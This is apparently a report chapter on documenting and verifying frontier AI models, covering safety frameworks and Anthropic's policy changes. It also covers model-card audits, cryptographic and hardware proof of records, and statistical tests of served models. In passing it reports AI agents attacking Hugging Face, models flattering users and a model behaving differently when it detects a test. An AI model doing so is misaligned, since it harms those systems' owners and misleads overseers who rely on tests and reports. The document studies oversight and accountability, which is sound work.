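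As of August 18, OpenAI had not yet updated the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to do so and described what it had done in the meantime. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now required stronger isolation for model-written programs, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

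These measures were expensive, but it is hard to say whether they satisfied the framework. OpenAI began the two-week pause because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, in an attack that didn't involve Astra. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it declared the Critical level reached.

The framework could mean that the duty to halt never applied, because Astra was only a possible Critical model until September 1, and by then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient. It could also mean that OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had published the missing standard. The wording is unclear partly because it required OpenAI only to specify the standard, not to publish it. A better action field would contain the standard, or a link to it, before any model reached the threshold.

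The framework also tells OpenAI's staff to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a level at which it works well enough. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got past this layer of protection. Other layers, such as filters and account checks, might have stopped many of those. OpenAI didn't publish the score it had required, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

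### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Deciding that a model hasn't reached a threshold can be just as hard. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research had two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would have to write a detailed case identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

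In February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. It said that confidently ruling the level out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The announcement included no score that would have settled the question. Anthropic still published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

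Anthropic therefore took at least part of the action that a positive finding would have required. Outsiders can often check the action more easily than the finding. They can't confirm that Opus 4.6 falls short of an entry-level researcher, but they can see that the report exists and judge its quality.

This approach works less well when the required action is harder to take. A company that is unsure whether it has reached a threshold will find it much easier to write a report as a precaution than to delay a model. The finding on whether it has reached the threshold still matters most for the actions that are hardest to take.

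### How thresholds change

A developer can change the threshold, the test or the action, and a reader who looks only at the finding may miss these changes. Anthropic has changed each at least once.

The first RSP named particular tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks and the best tests changed often. It also turned one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, into a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic kept the capability that triggered the safeguards the same but changed a footnote so that the required security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

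Anthropic made the largest change to its policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. The new version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to follow those recommendations if other companies didn't.

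Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

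Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that reaches the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has fallen behind them. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

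OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer. The decision rule in either company's record would therefore need to include conditions that depend on what other developers do.

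thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new policy's basic principle, and said he would normally have paid closer attention to its exact wording. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It added that the overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and other companies did next.

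These views are compatible. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and it is better to find that out early. But someone who had joined Anthropic because of the old promise gets little from the candour of the new one, and other companies' promises may now seem less reliable too. The criticism is stronger because Anthropic gave up the commitment before facing the situation it described, so no one could see whether it would hold.

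Smaller revisions followed quickly. In April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the pace of progress meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, because the old wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. In May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In July, it decided that the automated research threshold would not be reached if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Someone reading an earlier version could reasonably have concluded that the threshold had been reached in that case.

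A record that contains only "automated research: not reached" is therefore ambiguous. It needs the version of the policy and the date of the finding, and the developer needs to keep the old versions online. Anthropic does this, and for most of its recent revisions it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It lists none for the February rewrite. Since the rewrite changed so much, a redline might not have helped, and a reader has to compare the two documents by hand. With structured entries, software could have placed the old and new action fields side by side:

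```
Version 2.2:  don't train or deploy without safeguards that keep
              risk acceptable
Version 3.0:  follow company plan; delay if far enough ahead, or if
              all relevant competitors have stronger protection
```

These lines are a simplification, as short fields often are, but anyone comparing them would see at once that the commitment had become conditional.

### Fixed numbers and judgement

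A fixed number makes it easier to catch a company breaking its own rules. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Others weren't designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in the scale of training.

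Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed little risk and that the policy should be more flexible. It extended the deadline to six months because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. That was probably sensible, since a three-day delay did not affect safety. But it is much easier for an employee or outsider to show that Anthropic missed a deadline than to show that its argument was too weak.

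The weak test methods show why relying on a number alone is dangerous. A model that scores 35% without being allowed to reason might score 50% with reasoning, so a company could stay under a 40% threshold, deliberately or not, by testing poorly. Numbers also go out of date as models improve. Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the next model could be much more dangerous without scoring any higher.

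OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, suggests common thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A company could go past a threshold only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the main requirement to be that people can still monitor the model. It accepts that applying these standards will take some judgement.

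Perplexity is attractive because anyone can calculate it the same way for very different models. But the result depends on whether the tester counts words or tokens, so a shared threshold would have to fix the unit as well as the text. A lower score means better prediction, so a company that wanted to avoid triggering safeguards would have a reason to choose a text its model predicts badly. An independent body could prevent this by choosing the text. Showing that perplexity tracks the abilities people worry about, such as hacking, would be harder, because those abilities may depend heavily on later training with tools. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside it, presumably for reasons like this.

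Judgement can also lead a company to do more than its rules require. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. A strict numerical policy might not have required it. But if Anthropic had gone ahead with training in November, outsiders could not have cited a commitment to wait.

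It is probably best to use a published threshold to trigger a review and judgement to decide its outcome. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds before testing, so it could publish them unless a particular one would help an attacker. If a model crossed a threshold, the company would have to record its finding, the people responsible and their reasons, even if they decided the model was safe. It should also have to explain any change to a threshold made after seeing a score.

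Under that arrangement, Larkfield's head of security could still decide that 12 successes in 40 attempts were acceptable, perhaps because the simulated networks lacked alarms that most real companies have. She would have to sign her name to that reasoning in Alder Chat 3.0's record, and a customer whose network has those alarms could test whether she was right.

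## Checking that a record is complete and authentic

Larkfield's head of security can sign a decision, but her signature helps a customer only if the entry is in the record and nobody has changed it since. Missing entries are easier to detect than altered ones because software can search thousands of records for blanks. Researchers have been counting the blanks in model cards since 2022.

### What the audits found

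Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues found in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) that 60.38% of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no model card. The count predates ChatGPT, and the site now has many times more models.

Liang and colleagues counted again three months later. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers the site in recent years, when it was much larger. Jewitt and colleagues looked for cards during their licence audit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers only the most popular models.

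| Models counted | Date | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|
| All 55,280 on the site | July 2022 | 39.6% |
| All 74,970 on the site | October 2022 | 42.8% |
| The whole site | 2025 | 67.0% |
| 6,664 models in the licence audit | 2025 | 81.6% |
| The 500 most downloaded | January 2026 | 99.6% |

The share for the whole site rose from about 40% to about two thirds in three years. The last two figures cover only selected models, so they don't show that rise continuing. Popular models were already better documented in 2022, when models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

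A card can still contain very little. The median card in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* is 238 words long, and the shortest has 11 characters. When Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read 378 cards by hand, 52.4% had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards had that heading with nothing under it. About three in five of the headings were empty, and a program that searched only for headings would have counted those empty sections as complete.

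Developers also fill some sections far more often than others. In the cards from 2022, Liang and colleagues found a section on training in 74.3%, on limitations in 17.4%, on evaluation in 15.4% and on environmental impact in 2.0%. The text of 542 of the 639 environmental sections matched the templates of two model-building tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, so software apparently generated them.

Cards for popular models now mention safety more often. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords and counted safety-specific fields in 75.2% of their 500 models. But a keyword search can't distinguish a test from a disclaimer, and they found that many cards warned of harmful output without describing any test. Among these models, popularity barely predicted how much a card covered. The developer was a better predictor, as cards from Google and Meta tended to contain many of the keywords,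 while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

Judging the quality of an entry is much harder than finding it. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade how well 132 documents described their models, but their raters disagreed too often, so the researchers switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document covered a topic at all. Fewer than half of the documents covered 18 of the 22 topics. Only 32% mentioned uses the model wasn't suited to, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support what they said about ethics.

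Two model cards can get the same "yes" in a completeness check but differ greatly in quality. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model). A reader can tell from this that the model takes Dutch text, but not whether it can handle slang or legal documents. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in pictures, gives the exact image size and warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

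Whether a record looks complete also depends on the list of questions used to check it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 documentation requirements, drawn mainly from ethics guidelines. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer protected the model from outside attacks or how it protected the privacy of people in the data. Ten cards are a small sample, but a developer could fill every section of an ordinary template and still leave out both subjects.

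### Encouraging developers to fill the gaps

Bhat and colleagues also built DocML, a tool that reminds people what to write in a model card. It works inside a computational notebook, where data scientists keep their code and notes together. DocML shows the card's sections beside the code, describes what belongs in each, and warns anyone who exports a card with empty sections.

Sixteen people tried to improve an incomplete model card, eight of them using DocML. Three of the DocML users added something about ethics, and none of the other eight did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the sixteen were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group.

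The researchers had also planted three contradictions between the card and the code. Nobody fixed all three. Participants with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and those without it fixed ten. The reminders may have prompted people to write about more subjects, but they didn't help them notice errors in existing entries. The study used short sessions, so it can't show whether people would keep responding to the reminders in their normal work.

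Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards attract more users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards for them. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models as a control group.

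| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the control models rose by 2.4% in the first period, so the first batch of cards had no visible effect. In the second period the control group showed no significant change, so the second batch may have helped. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday held down downloads for the first batch. That seems unlikely, because the holiday came less than three weeks after both uploads and should have affected the control models too.

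The two batches together suggest that a card might increase downloads, but a trial with 42 models is too small to confirm it. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's quality, because an honest section on limitations should discourage some people from downloading the model.

### Why a completeness score can mislead

A single completeness score doesn't show which fields are blank. Suppose a template has ten fields, five about safety and five about format, such as file type and input length. If one card lacks two format fields and another lacks two safety fields, both score eight out of ten.

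The usual score is the total weight of the filled fields divided by the total weight of all the fields. If every field has a weight of 1, both cards score 8/10. If the safety fields count double, the total is 15, and the cards score 13/15 and 11/15. A designer could also weight each field by how many developers fill it in. If 90% fill each format field and 30% fill each safety field, the ranking reverses:

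| Weighting | Card lacking two format fields | Card lacking two safety fields |
|---|---|---|
| All fields equal | 80% | 80% |
| Safety fields count double | 87% | 73% |
| Fields weighted by how often developers fill them | 70% | 90% |

People have proposed both kinds of weighting. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 25% of its score to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, but only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, weight each field by the share of 240 popular projects that documented it:

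*s* = *f* / 240

where *f* is the number of projects that did so. Yang and colleagues stress that this measures common practice and not importance, and they use it to tell busy teams which fields to fill first. But they also add up the weights to decide when a group of fields is "sufficient". In their worked example, a group passes with 0.40 points out of a possible 2.4, or one sixth. A developer could pass while leaving out the subjects that everyone else leaves out.

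A score can also depend on who or what does the scoring. *AI Transparency Atlas* used software to score 50 models for less than $3. For each field, the software searched the web for documentation, three language models labelled what it found "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label was used. The 50 models lost the most points on deception, together losing 148 of a possible 200.

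Voting helps if the three judges make independent mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. But all three judges read the same search results, so if the search misses a system card, they will probably all mark its contents absent. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports no comparison with human judges. It also describes 23 fields, while its table lists 36, so anyone reusing the scheme should work from the table.

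The paper acknowledges that companies might write their documentation to get a high score, but argues that requiring specific detail makes this harder. That was probably truer when detailed prose took a long time to write.

A high score on required fields can mean very little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* scored 97,940 bills of materials, each for a model with more than 100 downloads. Every required field was full, but limitations, environmental information and other details specific to AI were often missing. The required fields contain little more than the basic structure of a CycloneDX file, which the generator has to produce anyway, so a full score on them shows that the generator worked.

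A list naming the missing fields would be more useful than a completeness percentage. It should separate blanks from entries marked "withheld", "unknown" and "not applicable". Larkfield could raise Alder Chat's percentage by writing "experienced experts" beside "Test run by" without telling the buyer who ran the test.

Software can also look for entries that can't both be true. It could flag a model that came out before its base model, or a link to a dataset record that doesn't exist. If Larkfield reported 71% on a single run of 40 tasks, the software could flag the score because 28 correct answers make 70% and 29 make 72.5%. These checks are easy to run, and they catch mistakes in records that have no blanks.

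### Letting a language model write the card

So many cards are missing that it makes sense to have language models write them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested how well this works on 48 models.

To test the tool that rearranges existing cards, the researchers broke each original card into separate facts, typically about 69, and checked which ones were still in the rearranged version. The median card lost 4.5% of its facts. Of 1,440 sections across all the cards, 28 had text in the wrong place and 147 needed corrections because the tool had invented or misread something. Most of the inventions were vague guesses, for instance about a model's intended users.

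The tool that writes new cards cites the model's files and any accompanying paper as its sources. Two other language models checked each section against the cited files, with a third to settle disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. Each of the other 22 had one to three wrong sections out of 34, so about 2% of all sections were wrong.

The true rate could be higher, because nobody verified the judges' decisions by hand. The judges also saw only the files that a card cited, so they couldn't detect contradictions between the card and other files.

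About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and its source, such as a wrong dataset size. For OpenAI's speech model Whisper large-v3, the tool wrote that the model splits sound into 80 frequency channels and cited the Whisper paper. The model's configuration file lists 128. The paper describes earlier versions of Whisper, so the tool cited a genuine source but gave the wrong number for large-v3.

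Another 23% had no support in any source. For example, the tool guessed one model's language from its name. A reader is unlikely to question that guess because it may well be right. The remaining 17% involved citations that the judges couldn't verify, sometimes because the researchers had removed or shortened a file.

The tool often left a section blank when it lacked information. It left the training datasets section empty in 17 cards, compared with three of the originals. But it also wrote about decision thresholds (the cut-offs at which a model's score leads to a decision) in 12 more cards than the developers did. Some of those entries may come from the papers, and others may be guesses. A person checking a generated card should start with the sections that developers usually leave empty.

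These 48 models were also easier for the tool than most, because the researchers picked popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words. The accompanying papers were the tool's most valuable source, and a model with no card is much less likely to have a paper. The tool would therefore have less information on the models for which people need it most.

A record should mark each machine-written entry as unchecked until a person has approved it, and should link the entry to the passage it came from. If there is no such passage, the entry should be "unknown".

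### Proving that a record is authentic

Suppose Larkfield completes Alder Chat's record and a website republishes it. A buyer wants to know whether Larkfield really wrote it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether the tests took place as described. There are four main methods, and each leaves something to trust:

| Method | What it proves | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone calculated the hash | Whoever supplied the hash, and every claim in the file |
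| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Every claim in the file |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on particular files and gave this result | The chip, and the choice of program and files |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation on a fixed but secret model gives this result | The choice of model and test |

The easiest check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The buyer downloads Alder Chat, calculates its hash and compares it with the one in the record. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But someone who could replace the model on Larkfield's page could probably replace the hash beside it too, so the buyer should get the recorded hash from somewhere else.

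Hashes can also show that secret information hasn't changed. Larkfield could publish the hash of Intrusion Set 4 before testing without revealing the exercises. If it later showed the exercises to a reviewer, the reviewer could confirm that Larkfield hadn't swapped hard ones for easy ones. A hash alone wouldn't hide something short like a score, because anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Larkfield would have to add a long random number to the score before hashing, and reveal that number later.

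A digital signature shows who signed a file. Larkfield keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Its software hashes the record and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record, but only someone with the private key can create a valid signature. If the signed record contains the hashes of the model's files, a buyer can compare them with the files received to detect whether the record has been attached to a different model.

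The buyer needs to be sure that the public key belongs to Larkfield and that nobody has stolen the private key. An old record's signature also remains valid, so a seller could pass off last year's test results as current unless the buyer checks the date and version.

A signature shows who made a claim and that the file is unaltered, but not that the claim is true. If OpenAI had signed its first HealthBench results for Astra, the signature would have been valid even though the results were wrong. The main benefit in such a case is that the company can't later deny having published them. For a test result, an independent tester's signature is more valuable because it shows that someone other than the developer is willing to take responsibility for the result.

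Signing a record while a model trains can make the record harder to alter later. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* describes how AIBoMGen produces signed bills of materials during training, with hashes and details of the data and computing environment. Even with signing, someone could give the system a badly labelled dataset.

Hardware attestation produces signed evidence of what a computer ran. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer controls. The program can add hashes of its input files and its result to the report.

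Larkfield could run Mendcode this way. The report would show that a model with a particular hash was tested by a known scoring program on a particular set of 200 programs and scored 71%. The buyer would never see the weights. Several systems mentioned in the same survey of bills of materials use such hardware. Laminator produces cards with verifiable statements about a model's properties, AICert links a model's training settings, the hashes of its data and its outputs, and Atlas (unrelated to *AI Transparency Atlas*) records the steps of a model's development.

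The evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip is secure, and researchers have broken the protections of several such processors. Larkfield could also run the test 20 times and publish only the best report, which would still be genuine. One remedy is a public log that people can add entries to but not delete them from, like the logs Atlas uses. If Larkfield had to register each run there before starting it, readers would know that the other 19 runs existed.

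Attested training has a similar limit. A report could prove that Larkfield trained Alder Chat on Larkfield Dialogues 3, but it wouldn't reveal that the dataset contained private medical letters.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. Larkfield first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that ties it to those weights without revealing them, much like the hash of the secret exercises. Its software then expresses the model's calculations as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking it usually takes far less computation than producing it.

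The difficulty is the cost of making the proof, which takes far more computing than running the model. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If Alder Chat had 7 billion parameters and used its full limit of 16,000 tokens on all 200 programs in all five runs, the proof would have to cover about

2 × 7 billion × 16,000 × 200 × 5 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷

operations. Proofs are much more practical for small models and for tests with one-word answers. Many proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights, and the rounded model may answer slightly differently from the one on sale.

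Spot checks can be a good substitute when Larkfield is willing to show a reviewer some of the evidence. Larkfield would first publish a hash of the logs of all 1,000 attempts, and the reviewer would then pick 50 at random to examine. Suppose the true score was 64% and Larkfield had faked 70 successes to reach 71%. The reviewer's sample would miss all 70 about one time in 40. If the reviewer chose before the hash was published, Larkfield would need only 50 convincing logs.

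For most records, signed hashes are the sensible minimum, since they take almost no effort to produce. The stronger methods make most sense for results that a company has a reason to misreport, such as Larkfield's score on Harbour Range 1, which determines whether it must restrict its product. But even with flawless proof that one version scored 71%, Larkfield could still send its online customers' questions to a cheaper version.

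## Testing whether the model behaves as documented

A customer who suspects Larkfield of switching models has to test whichever model is answering her questions. Suppose the record for Alder Chat 2.1 lists a 98% refusal rate for requests for help with stalking someone. She writes 200 such requests, sends them through Larkfield's website and counts 184 refusals, or 92%.

If the true rate is *p* and she sends *n* requests, she should expect *np* refusals, with a standard deviation of

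√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(200 × 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 2

She should therefore have seen about 196 refusals, but her count is six standard deviations lower. A model that refused 98% of such requests would produce a count this low in about one of every 300,000 tests.

This calculation treats 98% as exact, but Larkfield's figure also came from a test. If Larkfield had also sent only 200 requests and counted 196 refusals, two tests of the same model would differ by at least that much about one time in 100, so luck would be a more plausible explanation than the calculation suggests.

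Even if the customer can rule out chance, she can't yet accuse Larkfield of anything. Larkfield may have tested a different version, or used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) that told Alder Chat to be careful. Larkfield's test requests may have been blunter than hers. The two may also have counted refusals differently, since some answers decline to help and then explain how to find a person's address.

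### Five causes of a gap

Once she has ruled out chance and differences in counting, five causes remain:

| Cause | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's figure was wrong | Repeat Larkfield's test with the same requests, version and settings |
| The website serves a different model from the documented one | Compare its answers with those of a copy known to be genuine |
| Larkfield changed the model after release | Send the same requests at regular intervals, starting on release day |
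| Larkfield's requests didn't resemble real ones | Test with requests taken from real use, changing one condition at a time |
| The model behaves differently when it detects a test | Rewrite the requests to look less like a test, and compare the results |

The customer can narrow down the possible explanations by sending Larkfield's own 200 requests through the website. If she gets about 196 refusals, the difference comes from the requests. Her own may be closer to real use or look less like a test.

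If she gets about 184 again, the requests don't explain the difference. She can then download Alder Chat 2.1, check its hash and send it the same requests with Larkfield's settings. If it refuses about 196, that would mean the website is serving something else, such as a later version or the same model with a different system prompt. If it refuses about 184, that would suggest Larkfield's figure was wrong.

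Both experiments require Larkfield's requests. If the company won't publish them because it fears a later model will train on them, it could show them to an independent tester, as it did with Intrusion Set 4.

### Testing models against their specifications

Developers write most of their promises about a model's behaviour as sentences in a behaviour specification, with no percentages attached. Someone has to turn those sentences into tests.

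*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets a deliberately low standard. A developer's model should at least follow the developer's own specification, as judged by the developer's own model. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's specification, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered them, and other models judged whether each answer followed the statement.

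When each developer's model judged its own answers, Anthropic's followed the specification 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Self-judgement could have inflated these scores, but averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results.

The scores don't measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. They also developed all the prompts by trying them on GPT-4.1, which may have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for the others. Google's score is the hardest to interpret, since the company wrote the Sparrow rules for a different chatbot.

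Some of the low scores came from problems in the specifications. OpenAI's specification told models to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic safety advice. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR. The judges correctly marked these answers as violations of the specification's wording, but a bystander at a cardiac arrest would want the instructions.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for faults like this on a much larger scale. They started with a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which two of the values conflicted. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. A model can't both do the task as asked and give sound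 business advice.

Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). For each request, the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. By this measure, more than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

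They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on every answer. An answer counted as a failure if the majority found it ambiguous or non-compliant.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which they strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
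| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In the last row, where five models give very different answers and none is acceptable, the specification may require things that no answer can combine. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or that readers could interpret in several ways. No model could follow such a specification, so a developer can't keep a promise that its model does.

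The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, but judges who guessed would often agree too. Kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 48% of the time by guessing. Their actual agreement rate was less than halfway from that level to 100%.

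When judges disagree this often, the measured failure rate depends heavily on how their verdicts are combined. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's five models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by the judges' majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure. A record that reports how well a model follows its specification should therefore name the judges and the rule for combining their verdicts.

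All the models in these two studies are now old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their specifications, so nobody should use the scores to choose a model today. The methods would work just as well on current models.

### Finding out which model is answering

A tester has to compare many answers from the website with many from a genuine copy of the model, because most services set the temperature high enough that a model gives different answers to the same question.

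Suppose the customer asks both versions of Alder Chat 100 times to name a colour. The downloaded copy answers "blue" 62 times and the website 41 times. If both were the same model, a difference at least that large would occur in about three of every 1,000 such tests.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. The tester collects answers from the service and from the genuine model, then checks whether both samples could have come from the same source. One way to do this is to shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples differ as much as the original ones.

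To compare tests, the researchers assembled a million answers from five models, including answers from compressed copies and several commercial services. Compression is an obvious reason for a difference because compressed copies cost less to run, and Ahmed and colleagues cite two audits suggesting that companies may serve them without telling customers.

Resellers have even more room to substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give programmers access to well-known models. The researchers first used a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, to identify the model behind each service. They then ran a two-sample test on eight combinations of service and model, across three of the services, using questions from two reasoning tests and two safety tests. The two methods broadly agreed. For instance, one service's versions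 of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's on both reasoning tests.

They counted a test as failed if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If they ran all eight combinations on all four sets of questions, they ran 32 tests, and one or two would fail even if every reseller were honest. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, but the same model failing on several sets of questions is much stronger evidence.

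A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because the reseller may have added a system prompt or changed the temperature. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the questions the tester asked. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as a certificate that the service is faithful.

The method requires a trusted reference for comparison. For a downloadable model, this is a copy whose hash matches the record. For GPT-5, it is OpenAI's own service, so the tester can detect a reseller substituting another model but can't confirm that OpenAI is serving the model it documented. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the documented model, so the tester should mix in questions that an ordinary customer might ask.

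### When the developer changes the model

A record that is accurate when a model is released can soon become inaccurate. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them, although under OpenAI's own specification models were supposed to avoid this. The company withdrew the update and, according to Ahmed and colleagues, blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. It disclosed little more about how it tested behaviour until much later.

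Catching this kind of change requires regular checks after release. If the customer sends Alder Chat the same 200 requests every week, she'll easily notice a fall from 98% refusals to 92%. A fall to 96% is harder to spot, because 192 refusals is only two standard deviations below the expected 196. With 1,000 requests, the same fall would take the count from 980 to 960, a drop of about four and a half standard deviations.

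Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Someone who tests a model weekly and investigates every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time will look for a problem two or three times a year even when nothing has changed. It is sensible to repeat the test before complaining.

Changes after release also complicate comparisons with older models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have one score in its own card and another in Astra's, with no error in either. Readers can't easily tell whether Sol changed, the test changed or the difference is noise.

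### When tests don't resemble use

Developers often choose test questions because they are hard. OpenAI built one of the main safety tests in Astra's card from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The company cautions that the error rates are much less informative about average use, and it runs the test without the filters that protect the finished product. For both reasons, a customer would probably see a lower error rate than the one in the test.

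Choosing test questions because one model fails them can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on one request in ten, and their failures are independent. On a test built entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good.

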